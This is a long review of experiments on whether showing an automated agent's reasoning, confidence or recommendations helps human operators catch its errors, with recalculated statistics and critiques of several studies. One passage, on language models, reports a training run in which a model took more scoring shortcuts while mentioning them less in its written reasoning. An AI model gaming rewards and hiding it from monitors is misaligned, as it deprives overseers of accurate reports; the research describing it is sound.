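Experiments measure a change in the benefit much less precisely than the average benefit. If all four averages in a row of the table are equally precise and independent, the margin of error for the change is twice as wide as the margin for the average benefit. An experiment that measures an average benefit of six points with a margin of three would have a margin of six for the change, so it could miss a change of five points.

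Whether time pressure reduces the benefit can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the full display raises the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 when operators have 25 seconds, and from 0.78 to 0.84 when they have 12 seconds. The benefit is six percentage points both times, but measured in d' it falls from 0.38 to 0.22.

An armed force choosing a display for a fixed deadline only needs to know which display works better at that deadline. But if it wants to shorten the deadline because operators can now see the agent's reasoning, it needs evidence that the display cancels the harm of having less time. Tatasciore and Loft's results support using the fuller display at a fixed deadline, at least for overall accuracy, but they don't support shortening the deadline.

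### When other tasks compete

Other tasks can also take operators' attention, even when the deadline is no shorter. *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023) tested participants on the drone task with and without other tasks that the aid didn't help with. The extra tasks made people use the advice less accurately, take longer to decide and report a higher workload.

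The more transparent display improved accuracy when people had no extra tasks. When they did, it made them trust the aid more, decide faster and lean more towards agreeing with it, but it did not make them more accurate. This is worse than the result for time pressure, where the display helped overall.

A stronger lean towards agreeing means more missed errors unless people also get better at telling good advice from bad. The plain display in the first invented example has a d' of 1.70 and a c of −0.33. If a new display keeps d' the same but lowers c to −0.52, the hit rate rises from 0.88 to 0.91 and the correct-rejection rate falls from 0.70 to 0.63. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy still rises, from 84.4% to 85.8%.

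The pattern is close to what the pessimistic account of transparency predicts. People with other work to do may treat a detailed display as a reason to stop looking. They may also be making a sensible choice about how to use their time. In the convoy example, checking an 80% reliable agent took 2 minutes and saved 5.4 on average. If other tasks suffer during the check, it might be equivalent to losing 6 minutes, and it would make sense to skip it. The operator would still miss the error, but perhaps for the sake of more important work.

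To judge whether faster decisions are a benefit, researchers would need to know what people did with the time they saved. If they spent it on their other tasks and did those better, the faster decisions were useful. If the other tasks went no better, displaying the agent's reasoning mainly made people less careful.

Transparency can also interfere directly with an operator's other tasks. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, found that transparent displays raised workload and made people less efficient at multitasking and worse at monitoring the system. The Western Australian drone experiments have mostly found no increase in workload. Their participants usually had one decision to make at a time, so they could give the display their full attention.

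### What people skip under pressure

Experiments by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists in Berlin, show how time pressure affects operators' checking of automated aids that give advice without explaining it.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants screened X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds each. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before participants inspected the image, and the shorter time hurt performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came afterward, and the shorter time hurt only the people working alone.

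In the drone task, the recommendation is usually on the screen from the start, as in the first luggage experiment. Participants can accept it before looking at the map, so a fuller display may have to counter a problem that the early recommendation helped to create. The comparison is only suggestive, because the luggage aids gave no reasons and searching an image differs from comparing two vehicles.

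In a later luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of each image people looked at by covering it and having them uncover parts with the mouse. The computer recorded how much of the bag each person had uncovered before deciding. This "mouse-over" method can show that someone never looked at part of an image, but not that they understood the parts they uncovered. Moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, so people may search less than they would with an ordinary screen.

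Rieger and colleagues found that participants were correct 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the loss came from missed targets, whose share rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of false alarms rose by 4.0. People also did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%, p = .012).

A drone operator could also overlook a hazard that the aid has left out. If the operator cuts short the search of the map under pressure, they have nothing to compare with the display and may not notice that anything is missing.

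Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used the mouse-over method again in a task where people searched a simulated medical image for target letters. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other, with the same results. Pressure made people worse at detecting targets when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less under pressure and also when they had the aid.

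The aid protected people's performance, but this doesn't mean they caught its errors. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations and 95 are right. With plenty of time, people accept 90% of the correct ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 correct decisions. Under pressure, they accept 92% of the correct ones and reject only 22% of the wrong ones, which makes 87.4 + 1.1, also 88.5. Their accuracy is the same, but they now miss almost four of the five errors instead of two.

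The people in the invented example also score lower than the aid alone, and they would score 95 if they accepted all its recommendations. Rieger and Manzey likewise found in both medical experiments that a person and the aid together were worse at detecting targets than the aid alone, at every level of time pressure. This was mostly true in the 2020 luggage experiments as well.

Participants under pressure did not simply defer to the software. If they had followed a good aid every time, they would have done as well as it did, so they must have overruled it on some trials and done worse as a result. Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the recommendations without checking them thoroughly. People seem to have checked too little to judge when to disagree, but sometimes disagreed anyway.

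Showing the aid's reasoning might reduce such needless disagreement. In the drone experiments, it mostly increased hits. If a deadline makes people reject good advice on a hunch, seeing the reasons could lead them to accept it.

### Faces at a border and simulated strikes

Deadlines also made people rely more on automated facial recognition in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the software is right compared with the person.

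The paper also reviews earlier work on how much time people need to judge whether two images show the same face. Without pressure, they typically take five to six seconds. In one study, they were right about 60% of the time after seeing the images for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time with two seconds or no limit. In another, both novices and professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30. A tight limit therefore reduces accuracy even among experts, which matters because most participants in the drone experiments were students.

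Passport officers may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, far longer than comparing faces takes. But they have other things to do in that time, so the experiments' deadlines of a few seconds may still be close to the time officers have for the comparison.

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone pilots and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and some clearly didn't. Others were morally difficult because an attack risked harming civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds, and on some trials an AI system gave them a recommendation after they read the scenario but before they decided.

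Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly favored attacking, 2% of those that clearly favored not attacking, and 60% of the difficult ones. Scenario type was the only significant influence on attacks that Salatino and colleagues reported. But participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice (69 compared with 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only 4 seconds (71 compared with 73).

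Salatino and colleagues take the lower feeling of responsibility under pressure as evidence that pressure leads to overreliance. This evidence is thin because the drop is about two points on a 200-point scale, and feeling less responsible is not the same as following wrong advice. The percentage of attacks can't show overreliance either, because it combines responses to right and wrong recommendations. The study reports no correct-rejection rate, and the system didn't explain its advice, so we can't tell whether an explanation would have helped officers refuse a bad strike in four seconds.

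### Whether people had time to read the display

The simplest explanation for Tatasciore and Loft's result is that 12 seconds was too short to read the fuller display. Decision times from other drone experiments allow a rough check. When Gegoff and colleagues gave people up to 60 seconds per mission in 2023, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with the high display and 18.0 with the medium one. A limit of 25 seconds would leave enough time for most such decisions, but 12 seconds is shorter than either average.

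The deadline was therefore tight enough to hurt performance, but these times don't explain why the high display didn't reduce the harm. To meet a 12-second limit, participants would have to be 1.5 seconds faster than usual with the high display and 6 seconds faster with the medium display. If time were all that mattered, performance should have dropped less with the high display.

In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, by contrast, correct decisions took 15.7 seconds with the fullest display and 14.2 seconds with no display of reasoning, so a 12-second limit should have hurt people with the fullest display slightly more. But most studies have found that transparency shortens decisions or doesn't affect their length, as Gegoff and colleagues noted in 2023. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 experiment, correct decisions were also faster with the fuller display.

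These averages leave out wrong decisions. They also include the time for everything a participant does before answering, so we can't tell from them how long anyone spent reading the aid's reasoning.

People may also decide faster with a fuller display because they look at the map less. In the experiment with the calculator, Loft and colleagues found that transparency reduced both checking and decision time. If the display saves time partly by replacing independent checks, a deadline would further reduce the few that remain, and reading the display faster wouldn't restore them. This would explain why a display that speeds people up doesn't protect them from the effects of a deadline.

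The experiment with extra tasks also suggests that reading time isn't the whole explanation. Participants took longer to decide when they had other tasks, but within that condition they decided faster with the fuller display. Since they finished sooner than people with less to read, they apparently had some time left for checking, although they also had to use that time for the other tasks.

Telling people to slow down doesn't seem to be enough. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), also from the University of Western Australia, some participants received feedback when their trust in the aid was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not make their use of the aid more accurate.

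Limited attention may explain the evidence better than limited time does. Participants in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) did the drone task with no, medium or high transparency. More transparency improved accuracy only for people who scored well on attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. If extra tasks or a deadline use up the same capacity, someone who normally benefits from the display could stop benefiting. The study didn't vary time pressure, so this is a guess.

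Practice may matter too. In the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, which allowed up to 30 seconds per mission, the fuller display made no difference in the first block of 50 missions to decision time or sensitivity (the ability to tell good advice from bad). In the third block, people with the fuller display made correct decisions faster (t(56) = 2.51, p = .02) and had higher sensitivity (t(56) = 2.30, p = .03). Operators who have used a display for months might therefore cope with a 12-second limit better than students who have just learned to use it, although months of mostly correct advice might also make them less likely to check it.

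## Changing what the display shows and when

People who see more of an agent's reasoning usually accept more of its good advice, but they don't reliably reject more of its bad advice. Researchers have therefore tried other changes to the display, such as leaving out the recommendation, showing the reasoning only when people ask for it, and stating the agent's confidence.

### Information without a recommendation

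People can't accept a wrong recommendation if the display doesn't give one. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in their 2025 drone experiment. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group had only the map and the weights, and the other two also saw the system's scores, one in more detail than the other. The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5% of the missions with recommendations, which was ten or eleven per participant.

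Participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without (F(1,139) = 27.0, p < .001). Accepting every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, so people and system together did better than either alone. To reach 89%, participants must have rejected at least 37% of the wrong recommendations, even if they accepted every correct one.

But recommendations can raise overall accuracy while causing more mistakes on the missions where they are wrong. Suppose people without recommendations choose correctly on 85% of missions, whether or not the system has the right answer. With recommendations, they choose correctly on 93% of missions when the system is right and 70% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 89%, as in the experiment, but they make twice as many mistakes on the missions where the system is wrong. With these invented figures, recommendations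 would lower overall accuracy if the system were right less than 65% of the time.

Gegoff and colleagues compared accuracy over all missions. A direct test would compare choices with and without the recommendation only on missions with a wrong calculation. They also found that when participants had recommendations, seeing the system's information raised their sensitivity and made them more inclined to agree. With both recommendations and this information, accuracy was 91%. Participants could have reached that figure by accepting 94% of correct recommendations and rejecting 77% of wrong ones, or by accepting 96% and rejecting only 67%.

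The system's information significantly improved choices only when it was shown with a recommendation. However, the difference between showing it with and without a recommendation was not significant (p = .28), so it may be due to chance.

Removing the recommendation also leaves the system's mistakes on the screen. If the system has missed a storm that would slow a drone, the travel time it shows for that drone is still too low, and a participant who trusts the scores and applies the weights will choose the same wrong drone. This wouldn't count as misuse in the experiment, since there was no advice to accept, but the mission would go just as badly.

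Participants judged the accuracy of the system's information almost as well with recommendations as without. When they had both information and recommendations, they misjudged the information on 7% of missions but sent the wrong vehicle on 9%, so on at least about 2% of missions they judged the information correctly and still sent the wrong vehicle.

### Letting people ask for the reasoning

People might read an agent's reasoning more carefully if they have asked to see it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two 2025 experiments, using the drone task and an agent that was right 80% of the time. Participants completed 50 missions with a sparse display, 50 with a full one, and 50 in which they could choose either display.

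In Experiment 1, 73 participants first had six seconds to look at each mission without the agent's advice. They then rated its difficulty and, on missions where they had a choice, picked a display. They asked for the full display on 39% of these missions. Twelve people never asked for it and four always did. On average, participants rated the difficulty of the missions where they asked for it at 5.5 out of 10, and the others at 3.9.

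| Display in Experiment 1 | Hit rate | c | Correct-rejection rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sparse | 0.88 | −0.30 | 0.72 |
| Participant's choice | 0.91 | −0.42 | 0.69 |
| Always full | 0.92 | −0.48 | 0.67 |

The last column gives estimates calculated from the published hit rates and values of c, using the formula for c. The estimates are rough, but the same method gives rates within three percentage points of the published ones in the 2024 drone experiment. The estimates also match the order that Tatasciore and colleagues report, with correct rejections highest for the sparse display and lowest for the full one.

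The differences in correct rejections were not significant (F(2,142) = 2.44, p = .09). Each participant saw only ten wrong recommendations per display, so chance variation between trials alone gives a margin of error of about five points, roughly equal to the estimated gap between the sparse and full displays. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the full display helped people catch errors, and only weak evidence that it made them catch fewer. Letting people choose did not help either.

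One limitation of Experiment 1 is that participants in the choice condition had to pick a display before they saw the recommendation. They could ask for the reasoning because a mission looked hard, but not because the advice looked wrong. In Experiment 2, which had 88 new participants, the recommendation was on the screen from the start, and those in the choice condition could switch from the sparse display to the full one at any time. They did so on 43% of missions, but the correct-rejection rate again didn't differ significantly between the three conditions (F < 1). The hit rate was higher in both the full-display and choice conditions than with the sparse display.

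Even in Experiment 2, people seem to have asked mainly when a mission looked difficult. Of those who asked at least once, 63% gave this as their reason, citing, for example, several hazards on the routes or weights that were hard to combine. But the agent can miss a storm on an easy mission too. Difficulty is a good guide to when an operator needs help with the calculation, but it helps predict wrong advice only if the agent errs more often on difficult missions.

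The experiments can't show whether people used the reasoning well when they asked for it. They asked on harder missions, so comparing those missions with the rest would make the reasoning look less useful than it was. Tatasciore and colleagues decline to conclude that participants asked too rarely. A better test would grant a random half of the requests and compare how often people rejected wrong advice with and without the reasoning.

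Participants had little practical reason not to ask for the full display. The researchers considered adding a delay or clutter to it, as a real system might have, but dropped the idea because people in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask. In an earlier vehicle experiment they cite, participants asked on 68% of trials. Those participants decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were similarly accurate.

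Participants didn't ask for the full display significantly more often when the stakes were higher, either. In Experiment 1, the screen marked each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost participants more of their bonus. They asked for the full display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones (p = .10), and they caught about the same share of errors on both. The similar catch rates suggest that they weren't checking the map more closely on high-risk missions instead of asking for the agent's reasoning. In Loft and colleagues' experiment with the calculator, a similar incentive had led people to check more and catch more errors.

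### Showing how confident the agent is

A display could also show people which recommendations to check. In the 2024 drone experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the 131 students saw a label on each recommendation saying the agent was either "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". In training, they learned that these labels meant 60% and 90% confident, which matched how often the agent was right on missions with each label.

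The labels had no overall benefit. Participants who saw them had a correct-rejection rate of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.89, compared with 0.73 and 0.88 for those who didn't. But the results for each label show that people did respond to them.

| Label | Wrong recommendations, of 50 | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | d' | c | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 20 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 1.87 | −0.23 | 5.2 |
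| Highly confident | 5 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.80 | −0.53 | 1.8 |

Participants were less likely to accept a recommendation when the label showed that the agent was less confident, so they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. They distinguished good advice from bad about equally well under either label. Across both labels, they accepted seven of the 25 wrong recommendations, about as many as people who saw no labels.

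When the agent's advice carried a low-confidence label, people rejected 74% of wrong advice with the sparse display and 75% with the full one. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that this label would prompt people to study the agent's reasoning, which should have made the full display most helpful on those missions. The full display did not clearly offset the effect of the "highly confident" label either. Correct rejections were five percentage points higher with the full display on missions with that label, but the display's effect did not differ significantly between the two labels (p = .27).

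Participants used the labels reasonably. Under the equal-variance model, the value of c that gives the most correct decisions is about −0.22 for the lower label, almost exactly what participants had. For the higher label it is about −1.22, so participants were much more cautious than accuracy required. That caution helped them catch errors. They rejected 64% of wrong advice that carried the higher label, but with the most accurate threshold they would have rejected only about 37%.

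The labels also could not have helped much. An operator with a d' of 2.0 who always used the best threshold would decide correctly 87.3% of the time without the labels and 88.8% with them.

Confidence labels could be more useful if low-confidence advice were usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence accepted wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right. The same strategy would fail badly in the drone experiment, where most low-confidence advice was right.

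### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

Confidence ratings also did not help in a simulation of ships on a collision course. In Experiment 2 of a 2025 study by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 students steered a ship with advice from a program called Caskade. Caskade recommended a turn 16 seconds into each scenario, and the students then had eight seconds to choose one. Half of the students also saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage. Eight of its 32 recommendations to turn were wrong.

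People who saw the percentages followed 60.6% of the wrong advice, while those who didn't see them followed 51.3%. The difference wasn't significant (p = .27). The 95% confidence interval runs from 26 points worse with the percentages to 8 points better, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a large harm.

The percentages put the recommendations in the right order, but they made the differences in accuracy look much smaller than they were.

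| Type of problem | Displayed confidence | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 65–69% | 58% (7 of 12) |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% (8 of 11) |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% (9 of 9) |

A participant who saw 67% on one problem and 77% on another had little reason to treat the two recommendations very differently, although the first was far more likely to be wrong. The percentages may also have added little to what participants could already see, since people across both groups followed 81% of the advice on easy problems and 64% on difficult ones.

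Software's confidence is "calibrated" when it matches how often the software is right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024) reports that people relied on software less appropriately when its confidence was badly calibrated, and had trouble noticing the poor calibration. They noticed it more often when the researchers told them how well calibrated the confidence was.

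This is a serious limitation for an agent that errs because it lacks information. In the convoy example, an agent that has no information about the flood has no basis for lowering its confidence in the east road. It might display 90%, and the operator would be less likely to question the route. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of the same danger. Their experiment didn't test it, since the labels were accurate on average, but participants accepted 36% of wrong advice with the higher label and 26% with the lower one.

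The uncertainty statements in the American drone experiments avoid part of this problem because they list information the agent lacks. But an agent can report only the gaps it can detect. It couldn't list the flood as uncertain if its database marked the ford as open.

### Warnings and explanations in advance

A more direct approach is to warn people when they trust the agent too much or too little. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a fuller display made decisions more accurate, but the warnings didn't improve accuracy on their own or add to the display's benefit. A general warning may lead an operator to look again, but it doesn't identify what is missing, such as a storm.

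Before people start using an agent, designers can also explain how it makes its decisions. In Experiment 1 of the ship study, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students which three factors Caskade considered. Caskade gave each possible turn a penalty from 0 to 1 for passing too close to the other ship, another for straying from the original course, and another for breaking the rules of navigation, which in the simulation favoured turning right and passing behind the other ship. It then recommended the turn with the lowest total penalty.

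Participants rejected 32% of Caskade's wrong recommendations, compared with 15% in a 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues. The explanation may not have caused this apparently large improvement, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and the earlier version of Caskade didn't take the navigation rules into account. Both the advice and the standard for calling it wrong were therefore different. Each participant also received only four wrong recommendations.

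Participants in the new study were not good at telling right advice from wrong either. They followed 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice, which gives a d' of only about 0.1. They rejected more wrong advice than people in the earlier study did, but they rejected correct advice almost as often as wrong advice.

Pharmer and colleagues put more weight on how participants responded when Caskade correctly recommended turning left, against the usual rule. Participants followed this advice 61% of the time, which the researchers compare with 48% in the earlier study. They argue that people accepted the unusual advice because they knew Caskade had considered the rule. But the paper's introduction gives the earlier rate for left turns as 63%, which would mean there was no improvement. The 48% and 63% figures may cover different sets of trials, but the paper doesn't explain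 the difference.

### Was the "wrong" advice dangerous?

The results for safety raise a more basic doubt about the ship study. Pharmer and colleagues measured how far apart the ships were at their closest point, in pixels on the screen. A larger distance is safer. These are the averages for wrong advice in Experiment 2:

| Wrong advice | Distance when participants followed it | Distance when participants rejected it |
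|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 55.9 | 20.7 |
| Turn right | 58.2 | 20.9 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that participants were much safer when they followed the "wrong" advice. Rejecting that advice would count as catching an error, but it would leave less than half as much distance between the ships. Pharmer and colleagues don't discuss this.

One possible explanation is that Caskade's score combined safety with efficiency and compliance with the navigation rules. A left turn might leave more room between the ships but score worse overall because it breaks the rules. An operator who cared mainly about avoiding a collision would then be right to accept advice that the experiment counted as wrong.

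This works for the first row of the table but not for the second. A right turn follows the rules, so if breaking them always lost a full point, Caskade's "wrong" right turns started one point ahead of the left turns that scored higher overall. A left turn could make up at most one point through efficiency, so it also had to be safer to get the better total, yet the table shows the opposite. Participants might have turned too little when they rejected the advice, since they could choose a narrow or a wide turn, but the paper doesn't report which they chose.

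Alternatively, the two sets of distances may be swapped in the paper. In Experiment 1, participants passed at an average of 61 pixels when they followed correct advice and 32 when they rejected it, so the distances for wrong advice in Experiment 2 look like those expected for correct advice. The same table also gives compliance rates of 45.9% for wrong left turns and 53.8% for wrong right turns, while the text gives 56.6% for both together. An overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates it combines, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

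If the distances are swapped, following wrong advice was dangerous, and participants did it about half the time. If they are correct, many of the supposed mistakes kept the ships safer. Experiment 1 doesn't show which is true, because the average distance was about the same whether Caskade's advice was right or wrong (54.5 and 50.8 pixels, p = .18). The fall from 85% to 68% in following wrong advice is therefore poor evidence that explaining an agent's criteria helps people avoid collisions.

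## Explanations from machine-learning and language models

In most of the drone and convoy experiments, the display accurately showed what the agent's recommendation was based on, because the researchers had written a simple program or scripted the advice in advance. If the bar graph had no symbol for a storm, the recommendation did not take the storm into account. Explanations from software that learns from examples aren't guaranteed to be accurate in this way, because nobody wrote the rules the software follows.

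Such software is called a learned model, and its calculation may involve millions of numbers, far too many to display. A common method called LIME shows an approximation instead. To explain why a model judged a product review to be positive, LIME removes words from the review, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simpler formula to the results. The screen highlights the words that most affect the formula's result, which may not be the ones that most affected the model's answer.

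A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. The text may describe the steps that led to the answer, or it may be a plausible justification that had little to do with it. Training can make the text less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, the model took more shortcuts but mentioned them less. (A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended.)

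During the training run, the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked for shortcuts only in the written reasoning could therefore have found at most about 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The first run was small and was not part of any production model.

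### Agreeing more with right and wrong advice

Many early studies reported that explanations from learned models made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the software in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people distinguished fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the software's help, while the software alone was 87% accurate. Explanations could have raised accuracy simply by making people agree with the software more often, since agreeing every time would have made them 87% accurate.

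Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered multiple-choice reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The software was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who received advice saw the software's answer and its confidence. Some also saw its reasons, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

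Adding reasons didn't significantly change overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without highlights and 88% with highlights for the recommended answer (p = .24). But overall accuracy doesn't show that, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, giving reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each beer review had only two possible labels, so lower accuracy when the software was wrong means people caught fewer of its mistakes.

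On the book reviews, the same kind of highlighting improved participants' performance by 5% when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes without help and learned to rely on the software less. All participants judged the same 50 reviews, and the software got only eight wrong, so a few unusually obvious mistakes may account for the exception. If Bansal and colleagues are right, displayed reasoning should do less harm to a drone operator who can easily see the error on a map.

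One of the researchers wrote the LSAT arguments, condensing those for correct answers from a preparation book and composing those for wrong answers in the same style. People were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a competent argument, even though the argument had no connection to how the software chose the answer. The LSAT task is the closest of the three to advice from a language model, which can write a fluent case for almost any plan.

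### Making the error visible

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that drawing the proposed path through a maze reduced misuse in the largest mazes. They ran four further studies, bringing the total to 731 people. In one, they replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves, and they accepted wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation. A paragraph describing a drone's route may be just as hard to use, even when a line on the map would make the same error easy to see.

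Another version made the error as obvious as possible by turning the path blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong advice, though each saw only three wrong recommendations. The result suggests that people will reject advice they know is wrong.

However, the software had to detect the crossing to colour it, and software that can do that could also avoid recommending the path. In practice, the warning would have to come from a separate check, such as a program that compares the proposed route with current weather data. Operators would then catch the errors this program could detect, but might be less alert to others.

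Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait to see the software's explanation. This reduced misuse, but people also rejected correct advice more often. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Judging answers people can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who can follow an explanation but can't work out the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

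The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The first showed only the answer. The second showed the answer with the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it produced before answering. The third showed the answer with a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the major AI companies show their users. The fourth added an argument for the answer, and the fifth added arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards, so they could not describe how the first model had reached its answer.

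| Display | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.61 | 0.47 | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| With reasoning trace | 0.76 | 0.45 | 60% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| With summary of trace | 0.65 | 0.48 | 56% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| With argument for | 0.75 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| With arguments for and against | 0.68 | 0.53 | 60% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The correct-rejection rates, d' and c are calculated from the published hit rates and the share of accepted answers that were right. With the reasoning trace, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than with the answer alone, but also slightly more of the wrong ones (55% vs. 53%). Like the fuller displays in the Western Australian drone experiments, the trace raised the hit rate and left the correct-rejection rate about the same.

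People were equally accurate with the two-sided arguments and with the reasoning trace, at 60.4%, so Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace made people more inclined to agree with the answer, while the two-sided arguments left that tendency about the same as when they saw the answer alone. The two-sided arguments look better for catching errors, since people caught 53% of wrong answers with them and 45% with the trace. But each rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance alone could shift the difference by about 14 points either way.

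The paper's claim that explanations increased "false trust" is also misleading. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest when people saw only the answer (47%, compared with 42% when they saw the trace). People who saw traces accepted more wrong answers and more correct ones, but most of the additional answers they accepted were correct.

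These catch rates, which are close to 50%, shouldn't carry over to an operator who has a good map and can redo the calculation. They are more relevant when the operator has nothing to check the advice against, such as when the agent and the map rely on the same false report. Even in this study, traces and summaries seemed to help most on problems people already knew something about.

Palod and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used general-knowledge questions and tested other additions to a language model's answer. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones, as did inconsistencies in the explanation. A source gives people something to consult besides the model's own argument. A drone plan might link to the original weather report, which would help if the model had misread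 the report but not if the report was wrong.

People may also be poor judges of which explanations are faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw each kind separately. In Palod and colleagues' own study, participants rated traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although the trace was the only text that came from that process.

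### Which faults people notice in written reasoning

In the drone experiments, the aid often erred by leaving out a hazard. Omissions also seem to be hard to notice in a language model's written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important fact or step, adding a contradiction, or inserting a made-up detail. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained an error.

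People reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with a made-up detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound texts, so the omission figure includes some guessing. Omissions barely reduced people's agreement with the model's verdict, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

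The low detection rate for omissions probably carries over to written explanations of drone plans, since a paragraph can read smoothly even if it leaves out a storm. The drone display showed each hazard symbol in a regular place, which should make a gap easier to see. An operator might therefore do better with a fixed list of hazards, each marked as counted or not counted, than with a well-written paragraph. Park and colleagues didn't test such a list, and their exact percentages may not apply to drone plans, partly because moral judgements are more open to dispute than travel times.

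The question about errors may also have made participants look harder than they otherwise would. Operators don't usually get a reminder before each recommendation that the reasoning may be flawed. On the other hand, each participant saw only one text and had no chance to learn what the model tended to leave out.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they agreed with or trusted the model. The estimated effect would reduce a 50% chance of reporting an error to about 38%. The estimate combines results from flawed and sound texts, so people may have become less willing to report any error rather than worse at spotting real ones. Either way, an operator who reads that a route is "clearly" the safest may be less likely to challenge it, and a trust questionnaire might not reveal the change.

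Everyone in the study saw reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have rejected more wrong verdicts without it. The study also measured whether people found fault with the reasoning, which is different from rejecting the verdict because a model can give bad reasons for a good plan.

### Telling people where the software is weak

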